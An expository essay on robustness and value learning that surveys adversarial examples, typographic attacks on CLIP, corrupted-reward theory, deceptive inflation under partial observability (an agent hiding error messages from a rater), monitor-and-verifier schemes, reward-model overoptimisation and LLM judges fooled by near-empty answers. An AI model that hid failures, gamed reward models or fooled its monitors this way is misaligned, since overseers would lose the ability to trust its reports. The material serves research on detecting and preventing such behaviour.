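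Researchers have long disagreed about where the mismatch comes from. An image that fools one network often fools others, which may even give the same wrong answer. This is evidence against the view that adversarial examples are bugs, accidental quirks of a hastily fitted program, because separate programs would be unlikely to share a bug. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. As Davis describes their experiment, they trained a network only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels, such as birds altered to look like bicycles to a network and labelled "bicycle". The trained network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help identify real bicycles.

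Davis also describes evidence for the other side. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point was on. It made no mistakes on 10 million random points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points. The network had found a rule that was almost always right, even though the spheres had no useful features that were invisible to people.

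More data and computing power may remove adversarial examples if they are mostly bugs. But if they are mostly useful patterns, the network has done what it was trained to do, and someone still has to specify that only the patterns people use should count, which is a small alignment problem. Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting these patterns means giving up on aligning machine vision with human vision. They also doubt that the patterns fully explain adversarial examples, since robust networks compress the entire manifold and don't just ignore particular features.

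Adversarial training solves part of this problem without interpretability. The developer repeatedly searches for small changes to an input that fool the network, then trains it to give the original answer despite them. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, fooling the resulting network took larger changes. These tended to be meaningful to a person, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4.

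In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that more computing power alone would not remove the "weird squiggles" in what networks learn. Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. Davis tentatively sided with Christiano, partly because attacks on robust image models can also change what people see. If Christiano was right, researchers can make vision models robust without understanding how they work. But one reader replied to Davis that adversarial training requires the correct label for each altered input. Researchers can safely assume that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, but they have no similar rule for judging whether a slightly altered plan is still a good one.

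### Why robust networks are easier to read

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients. Saliency maps are based on gradients, so a robust network's map tends to follow the parts of an image that matter to people, while a standard network's map is closer to speckle. Interpretability may also improve robustness. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists several techniques developed for interpretability, such as smoothing a network's explanations, that also made networks harder to attack.

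One possible common cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by making features share them. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, a list of numbers of length 1. When the network reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i,

where vⱼ · vᵢ measures how far the two directions overlap. The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose the overlaps are all 0.1 and the network ignores any reading below 0.2. On an ordinary image, three other features might be active at 0.5, which adds 0.15, so nothing happens. An attacker who activates 100 features at just 0.05 each adds 0.5 and makes the network detect something that isn't there. The attacker's change is also smaller overall, by the usual measure of distance.

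Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If so, making a network robust would also make it easier to interpret, but the network could no longer store as many features.

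In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but may not be necessary. In their toy task, attacks closely matched the ones they had predicted from the overlaps between feature directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions that didn't overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers with a narrow final layer, the overlaps between classes also largely predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The match was much weaker when the layer was wide.

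In larger networks, nobody knows the true features, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of robust image networks more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. But Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly an autoencoder's activity is spread, found that adversarial training can increase that number. It as much as doubled in networks trained to distinguish two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those trained on ten. They think adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this evidence and concluded that shared directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that how often they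 do so in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

### A model that reads the label

The best-known case of interpretability research exposing a weakness involves CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures of a thing and its written name. According to OpenAI, one neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Such typographic attacks, which use written text to mislead the model, can be carried out with just a pen and paper.

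The neurons gave a mechanism for the weakness, but interpretability may not have provided the first clue to it. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew it was using text to classify images.

Later researchers used what they learned about the model's internal workings to repair it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP's attention heads, which gather information from different parts of an image, rather than the neurons Goh and colleagues had found. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. They then switched off the heads that attended most to the text, one by one, skipping any whose removal didn't help, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one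 percentage point. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on images with misleading words by up to 31 points, depending on the model and the set of images.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the relevant heads by learning a separate set of features for each one. They report improvements of up to 46.9% under attack and a loss of at most about 1% on ordinary images. Another version of their method suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong, which reduces the loss further.

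These repairs can reduce a model's ability to read text, which tests of object recognition don't measure. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where manipulation by text is a bigger risk than losing the ability to read it. The models would be a poor fit for a self-driving car, which has to read speed limit signs. The repairs also deal only with written words, so an attacker can still attack the model by altering the pixels in other ways.

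CLIP can also be repaired without interpretability. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) leaves the model unchanged and adds a learned prefix to the text descriptions that CLIP compares with an image. In one test, this raised accuracy on real typographic attacks from about 47% to 63% and lowered it on ordinary images by about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, so looking inside the model seems to help, but it wasn't necessary for progress.

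### The claim that interpretability comes first

Some researchers give interpretability the foundational role that *The Hammer and the Nuke* gives robustness. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, call internal transparency "a basic requirement for building aligned systems". They argue that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve a model's outputs but don't check the reasoning that produces them. A model could therefore behave well in every test while pursuing a goal its developers would reject, and more robust perception wouldn't reveal that goal.

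Both claims rest on much the same argument, that something could go wrong unnoticed and no other method is trustworthy until it is dealt with. Even if both dangers are real, the claims can't both be right about what comes first. Sengupta and colleagues also admit that interpretability, the foundation they propose, is weak. Its methods are hard to apply to the largest models, several different explanations may fit the same behaviour, and auditors may accept a convincing but false explanation. They note that one popular tool, SHAP, can be manipulated to attribute a decision to harmless features when it depended on sensitive ones. An auditor who relies on such a tool needs it to be robust, and the instability of features under paraphrase suggests the same need.

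Partial progress on robustness can help with interpretability, and vice versa, but the evidence shows that neither needs the other to be complete, so researchers can start on either. Adversarial training has made networks considerably more robust without anyone examining their features. Hufe and colleagues found the attention heads that read text in a model even though handwritten words could fool it, because they chose the test images themselves and knew where the text was.

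The operational reading of the priority claim is consistent with this. A monitor that an attacker can blind is unreliable, no matter how its developers might eventually fix it. If the fix requires interpretability, they need both robustness and interpretability. The sequencing reading is much weaker because some robustness work is interpretability work. Telling interpretability researchers to wait could therefore delay robustness too.

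The dependence on alignment is also only partly circular. Salvatore and colleagues ask whether a network's concept of a cat matches ours, which is separate from intent alignment. Developers could therefore align a system's concepts first, use them to make its perception robust, and then work on its aims. This order doesn't work when the concept is itself a value, such as "considerate driving". To judge considerate driving robustly, a reward model needs a concept of it that matches people's, and learning that concept is already a large part of alignment.

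## Learning values from corrupted evidence

A system has to learn a value such as "considerate driving" from evidence that people provide, and that evidence can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a manager rates the work of the AI office assistant that pays invoices. The assistant misses a payment, but its training data record a thumbs up. A software fault may have recorded the manager's thumbs down as a thumbs up. The manager may have pressed thumbs up because the log left out the missed payment. Or the manager may have known about the missed payment and approved anyway, because the assistant had wrongly persuaded them that suppliers don't mind waiting.

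The data look the same in all three cases. In the first, the learner is wrong about what the teacher did. In the second, the teacher is wrong about what the assistant did. In the third, both have the facts right, but the teacher's judgement is wrong. *The Hammer and the Nuke* is about agents with flawed perceptions, so its argument applies most directly to the first case.

### A reward that may be false

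*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the first case mathematically. In one of its examples, a real agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The model also covers agents that deliberately seize control of their reward.

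The model is a Markov decision process with two rewards for each state s. The true reward R(s) is what the designers want, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

In the shower, C_s turns any true reward into 1, while in a state without corruption it leaves the reward unchanged. The agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. Zhang and colleagues' adversary falsified the state, but here the agent always knows which state it is in, so even a robot with flawless vision can receive a corrupted reward.

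Suppose the robot can stand in the kitchen or the shower, and observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These rewards may be accurate, or corruption may have reversed them, so that the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot would observe the same rewards in either case, so it can never tell which is true. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, it earns x per step if the rewards are accurate and 1 − x if they are reversed. A fully informed robot would earn 1 in either case, so the regret per step is 1 − x or x, and the larger of these is at least ½. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting its time equally, which it could do by tossing a coin.

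Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. For any world with true reward R(s), there is another with true reward 1 − R(s) and a corruption function that produces identical observations. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. If every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

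Learning from demonstrations has the same problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that watches a noisy expert without knowing how much noise there is. An expert who appears to brake 80% of the time may always intend to brake, with noise changing 20% of their actions, or may intend to brake only 80% of the time, with no noise. More demonstrations won't settle which is true.

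Errors are much easier to correct when their rates are known. Suppose a system records 20% of good answers as bad and 10% of bad answers as good. If a share g of the answers is good, the system will record a share 0.8g + 0.1(1 − g) as good. So if it records 66% as good, 80% actually are. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that a similar correction removes the bias from a reward model's training, provided that the correction uses the true error rates and they add up to less than 100%. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the system would record 40% of answers as good however many were actually good, so the true share could not be worked out from the recorded one.

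The original model also assumes that the agent can see its state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that if part of the state is hidden, a reward model that scores only the current observation can have the wrong structure. For example, a tidy kitchen looks the same whether the robot threw the rubbish away or hid it in a cupboard. To tell the difference, the reward model needs an estimate of the hidden state based on the whole history.

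### Learning about a state from somewhere else

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to escape the no-free-lunch result. Everitt and colleagues assumed that designers can guarantee some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even with only two corrupt states, they could construct environments in which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has nearly the worst possible regret, as does an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. This happens because an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes elsewhere will correct the error.

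Decoupled feedback removes this restriction. In each state s, the agent receives a report about the reward of some state s′, possibly different from s. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the reports it receives there. With ordinary feedback, it observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards of A and B could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) if B is corrupt, or (1, 1) if A is. With decoupled feedback, it receives reports about both rooms in each room, and they all give (0, 1). Any other values would require both rooms to be corrupt, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

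Two rooms were enough here only because their reports agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent, like the operator with two thermometers, could not have told which was right. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most q states give false reports, an agent can learn every true reward as long as it can get reports on each state from at least one state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states in all. With more than 2q reports, the majority is right, so redundancy can replace a channel the agent knows it can trust. Fawzi and colleagues found the same threshold for sensors.

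The most important condition is that whether a report is corrupted must depend on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. A sensor that fails in the shower meets this condition. A supervisor with a mistaken opinion of showers does not, because they will repeat it in every room, and more reports from them add no information. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such errors need different assumptions.

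The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other, and the corruption must not change over time. The proof guarantees only that learning takes a finite time, which may be very long. If D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, the bound for an agent that wanders at random is

4 × D × (number of actions)^(2D) × (number of states)³.

With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this comes to about 21 billion steps, though a more purposeful agent would presumably need far fewer.

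Some methods of value learning come closer to meeting these conditions than others. Stories could provide the necessary redundancy, because an agent can hear about any situation without being in it. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could provide a safe state. Everitt and colleagues were less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what a person wants by watching them act.

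They gave an example with two places, A and B. A person wants to be in A, but their attempts to get there from B succeed only half the time. The robot's senses are faulty in B, so it always sees the person trying to stay there. From the robot's point of view, either its senses are faulty and the person wants to leave B, or its senses are sound and the person wants to stay but fails half the time. Both explanations fit everything the robot sees, and the person's actions in A have no effect that could show which is right. A robot that considers its senses more likely to be sound than faulty will keep the person in B forever. The failure is in the robot's perception, not its intent, because it is trying to do what the person wants.

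Even when the evidence is sufficient, the learner has to use it correctly. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a game with two buttons, one of which awards a point, and a scorekeeper who reports the results. If the reports reverse, the buttons may have swapped or the scorekeeper may have started lying. The models also received an independent record of one round's true result, which settles the question because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it called an honest one a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. The models were old and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models may do much better. Still, a learner that rejects honest feedback this often will lose much of the benefit of cross-checking.

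An agent can also limit the damage without better evidence. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among all the states with a high observed reward instead of going to the one with the highest. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. In a small grid world with one corrupt square and four good ones, a standard agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01 per step, and a quantilising agent averaged 0.77. With only one good square, the same quantilising agent averaged 0.05. The method works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which designers may not be able to arrange.

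### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In the second version of the invoice case, the software records the manager's rating correctly, but the manager has seen only part of the assistant's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback under this condition. The agent sees the full state of the world, while the rater sees only observations, such as a log file. The rater uses the log to form a belief about what probably happened, and rates the agent's work by its average value under that belief. Standard training treats the rating as a judgement of what really happened, so it favours whatever looks best to the rater.

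They defined two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the agent's work looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and true value are both lower, which means it gives up true value to look better. If training chooses a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, then by the equation its overestimation error must be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both. Lang and colleagues therefore proved that at least one of the two failures must occur, as long as what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

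To illustrate deceptive inflation, they described an agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point, installing CUDA successfully earns 10, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages, but the rater considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than a visible one. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

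| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure has a value of 1 − 5 = −4, and a hidden one −5. But the rater values a log with no mention of CUDA at −2, halfway between −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping early. Hiding a failure therefore raises its apparent value from −4 to −2, so training selects the agent that hides errors. The agent has only learned which command earns better ratings and need not intend to deceive anyone.

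In their example of overjustification, an agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then try to install NumPy, worth 5. The NumPy installation succeeds half the time. A failure subtracts 1 point and always appears in the log. A success appears only if the agent asks for a long log, which annoys the rater and subtracts 1 point. This rater is suspicious, and when the log mentions only Python, they think there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed too.

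| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tries NumPy with a short log | 3 | 0.75 |
| Tries NumPy with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Training selects the long log, which has half a point less true value than the short log but shows that the work was done. A more trusting rater would not solve the problem. If the rater thought there was a 90% chance that NumPy was installed, stopping after Python would have an apparent value of 5.5, and the agent would learn to take credit for work it never attempted. Training will never select the short log, the best choice, at any level of trust, because a silent success looks exactly like stopping early and trying also risks a visible failure.

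The rater's suspicion helps in the CUDA example, where the agent stops hiding errors once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. But if CUDA installs so rarely that the agent should stop after installing the driver, the same suspicion leads it to try CUDA anyway, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

### Recovering the true values

Lang and colleagues then asked whether a learner could do better if it knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log. Let G list the true value of everything that might happen, and let the matrix B give the probability the rater assigns, on seeing each log, to each thing that might have happened. With enough comparisons, the learner can work out B × G from the ratings, up to a constant. This product gives the average value for each log under the rater's beliefs. If two different lists of values give the same averages, they produce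 the same ratings, so the learner cannot tell them apart however many comparisons it sees.

Some of these alternatives can be ruled out because a sequence of events gets its value by adding up the rewards of its steps. The true values are recoverable, up to a constant, exactly when no other list of values both adds up in this way and fits the ratings. In Lang and colleagues' notation, the condition is

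ker B ∩ im Γ = {0},

where ker B contains the changes in value that leave every average the same, and im Γ contains those that could come from rewards for individual steps.

The Python example meets this condition. We can set the value of doing nothing to 0. If the agent tries NumPy before Python, it fails visibly and the rating is −1, so a visible failure is worth −1. Python followed by a visible failure gets a rating of 0, so Python is worth 1. The log that mentions only Python gets a rating of 1.5, and the learner knows that the rater assigns a 10% chance to a silent success. If x is the value of that outcome, then 0.1x + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so x = 6, which is correct. As with decoupled feedback, the learner uses ratings of other events to work out the value of something the rater can't see.

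The CUDA example does not meet the condition. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. If the rater thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each produces the same ratings as a reward of 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for one with errors hidden. A learner that settled on the second pair would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

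In all four simulated tests, standard training produced the wrong policy. Training that modelled the rater's beliefs produced the right policy in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the ratings left some ambiguity.

They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater cause errors in the learned values that shrink in proportion as the model improves. But the errors in the values can still be much larger than the errors in the model. If the learner in the Python example believed that the rater saw a 20% chance of a silent success, it would calculate x = 3.5 instead of 6. A success with a long log is worth 5, so the learner would go back to producing long logs.

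No real rater has a probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with features, the general properties that a rater thinks the agent's behaviour has. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and gave it good ratings. A learner given these raters' beliefs could attribute the good ratings to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the ball.

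In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across all the observations to separate the features. They don't vary enough if, for example, the rater thinks a robot was quick in exactly the videos where they also think it was careful, because then no number of ratings will show which they value. The learner can use its own, larger set of features instead of the rater's exact ones, as long as a linear translation leads from these to the rater's features in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest looking for such a set inside large AI models, and compare the translation to sparse autoencoders. This could be a useful application of interpretability tools, but it would inherit their unreliability. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and they present the idea as a preliminary proposal.

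In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods based on raters' beliefs need somebody to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended work. They instead use a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and report any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier upholds it. They prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's scores are always close enough to the true scores. The true score of a correct report is always at least c higher than that of an incorrect one, so the verifier's average error on any report must be less than c/2 for it to score correct reports higher.

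In tests with small language models, this method reduced deception more than earlier methods, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But it moves the need for robustness to the verifier, a helper model that an agent might learn to fool, and its guarantee requires the verifier to have good worst-case robustness.

### When the teacher's judgement can be misled

The discussion so far has assumed that the rater is wrong only about the facts and would judge correctly with complete information. Wei Dai's 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* index page, questions this assumption. Dai argues by analogy with machine learning systems, which behave badly on adversarial examples and in conditions unlike their training. There seems to be no reason to expect human values to be different. People's values may lead to sensible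 judgments only in a fairly small range of familiar situations.

If so, even an AI that sincerely tries to help could lead people outside that range. It might give them power or new options faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent entertainment more addictive than any video game. By trying to find out what people like best, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked it for moral guidance.

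Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. An AI trying to change someone's values can easily measure its success by checking whether the person now agrees. An AI trying to protect the person has a goal that is much harder to define, because it has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Cutting the person off from all outside contact would protect them but also stop them from learning anything.

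One objection is that human values cannot have adversarial examples because they are themselves the standard, so a person who comes to approve of something new has simply changed their mind. Dai replied that in situations where someone's value judgments become essentially random, it doesn't seem right to treat those judgments as what they really want. This is plausible, but telling which changes of mind are mistakes requires some other standard for what the person really wants, such as what they would conclude after careful thought among people they trust.

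Another objection is that people can reason explicitly, and so may notice when their intuitions have stopped making sense. A classifier usually has no second way to check its judgments. Dai agreed that this offers people some protection, but pointed out that intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and that one can override the other. In terms of decoupled feedback, intuition and reasoning are two reports that may share a source of corruption. Dai gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples of people exploiting this weakness in others, and expected a powerful AI to be much better at exploiting it.

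These examples show that people's judgement can be misled, but not how often this would happen or how narrow the range of situations is in which their judgement is reliable. The analogy with classifiers is also weak evidence about the size of that range. Image classifiers can fail on images almost identical to their training examples, whereas explicit reasoning has worked fairly well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai's argument is therefore a good reason to study the problem, though it is weak evidence of how severe the problem is.

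Dale and Saad raise a different doubt about human values in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped at least some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. If these arguments succeed, a value could be defective even in a familiar situation and without anyone having manipulated it, so protecting people from persuasive AI would not help.

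### What a more robust AI would repair

Better perception in the learner directly addresses only the first of the three explanations for the manager's thumbs up. A learner that records and interprets people's responses correctly, or can check them against enough independent reports, won't mistake a thumbs down for approval. This supports a limited version of the claim that robustness is a precondition for value learning. The evidence as a whole must be reliable enough to identify what people want, although any one channel may be faulty.

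In the second case, the assistant already knows that it missed the payment, so improving its perception doesn't help the manager find out. It might even make matters worse, because an agent that is better at recognising failures may also be better at recognising which ones a rater will miss. The remedy has to change what the manager sees or how the learner interprets the rating. The assistant could help by telling the manager what happened, but ratings from a manager with a partial view may have taught it not to report honestly.

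In the third case, a perfectly robust learner would accurately learn the manager's misled judgement. It could notice that the manager's opinion changed after a persuasive message and treat the new opinion with caution. But the manager may have changed their mind for a good reason, and the learner can't determine which opinion to follow through better perception alone.

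## Learned judges of behaviour under optimisation

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the manager's ratings of the office assistant. The manager tended to approve longer reports, because careful work usually gave the assistant more to report, so the reward model learns to score longer reports higher. The assistant can then get a higher score by writing more about the same work, and training makes its reports longer and longer. Training exploits the reward model's error much as an attacker would, by trying things and keeping whatever scores well, even though nobody attacked the model or falsified a rating.

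The strongest practical case for putting robustness first comes from *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, in which FAR.AI's Adam Gleave argued that most alignment proposals depend on helper models. Training rewards the main model for whatever the helper scores highly, even when the score is wrong. If the helper is easy to fool, the main model will learn to fool it, and the proposal will fail.

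The essay gives subjective ratings of the risk for several kinds of proposal, based on the main model's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability depends on the main model's computing power and the information it has about the helper, which could range from a rough idea of the checks to a full copy of the helper's program. Incentive depends mostly on how directly training pushes against the helper.

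| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

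A model that learns by imitation gets no reward for fooling a judge. The closest it can come to cheating is memorising its examples, which is fairly harmless, but it can't get much better than the people it imitates. Amplification is meant to overcome that limit by letting the model ask questions of copies of itself. The model has good reason to avoid questions that would cause the copies to make mistakes. But it shares their weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

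Auditing tools carry less risk because the main model gets no reward for passing an audit. But if developers use the results to adjust training, they still indirectly apply some optimisation pressure to pass. A developer who keeps changing the training until the audit finds no problems may end up with a model that is only good at passing audits.

On this argument, the helper is the component that most needs to be robust. Gleave was less worried about a main model that has good aims but is easy to fool, which would not necessarily be dangerous. *The Hammer and the Nuke* has nearly the opposite emphasis, since its argument is about the main agent's senses.

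### Quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the standard evidence that training exploits a reward model. Asking people to rate every version of a model would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as true quality. They had this model compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and then optimised a language model against one of the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the language model's answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

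The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model's behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, true quality closely followed the formula

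quality = d × (a − b × d),

where the starting model has a quality of 0. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b how fast the reward model's mistakes catch up.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, where the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero, its starting value, at d = 10. Optimising further makes the model worse than it was at the start. If a more robust reward model halved b, quality would peak at d = 10 with a value of 5.

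Best-of-n increases the distance d slowly. Choosing from 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a d of only about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances because it changes the model itself. Under reinforcement learning, true quality followed a slightly different curve, d × (a − b × log d), with its own values of a and b.

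Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. Suppose its score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the main model moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For example, length may be a good sign of quality among ordinary reports but a bad one among 50-page reports. Gao and colleagues thought b came mostly from errors of this kind. They found that b shrank steadily as reward models got larger, and interpreted this as an improvement in robustness.

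They were also surprised to find that a main model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model any more than one with 1.2 billion. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but they compared only two sizes and warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Scores that change when the meaning doesn't

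More recently, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models directly, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. It altered the answers' wording, spelling or layout in 28 ways that did not change which was better, and measured how often the models still preferred the better answer. Changing only the format of answers to mathematical problems cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73% in one case, and some other changes pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. The problem appeared in large and small models, and in models that output a score as well as those that name the better answer in words.

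Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the usual way.

| Type of question | Usual training, original answers | Usual training, altered answers | Robust training, original answers | Robust training, altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
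| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Robust training reduced the drop in accuracy on altered answers for every type of question, even when the answers were altered in ways it had not covered. But it also lowered accuracy on the original answers. On safety questions the robust reward model was less accurate even on the altered answers, so a smaller drop did not always mean better judgement. Robust training did have some practical benefit, since a language model aligned with the robust reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against one aligned with a standard reward model.

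Wu and colleagues applied the same alterations to every reward model and expected attacks tailored to a particular model to do more damage. Some judges fail badly even when attacks aren't tailored to them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes research in which language models acting as judges accepted answers with almost no content up to 80% or 90% of the time. In the same research, a model in training discovered the flaw by itself and stopped giving real answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that retrained judges resisted this trick while remaining accurate, with one scoring 95% on a public benchmark. This is encouraging, but resistance to a known trick is weak evidence that a judge will resist unknown ones.

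### The reply that people will correct the judge

After the essay came out, one critic made a strong objection to Gleave, arguing that developers can repeatedly collect new ratings of the main model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, rather than optimise against a fixed reward model indefinitely. If the office assistant starts padding its reports, the manager will notice and mark them down, and the next reward model will learn to score padded reports lower.

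The critic concluded that a reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model is currently giving, not every possible answer. Each batch of ratings allows a little more optimisation, so a fragile reward model only means that developers must collect more ratings. The critic expected the extra ratings to stay manageable, because larger models seem to learn from fewer ratings and companies have strong commercial reasons to make further improvements. The argument assumes that the people giving the ratings are not fooled themselves.

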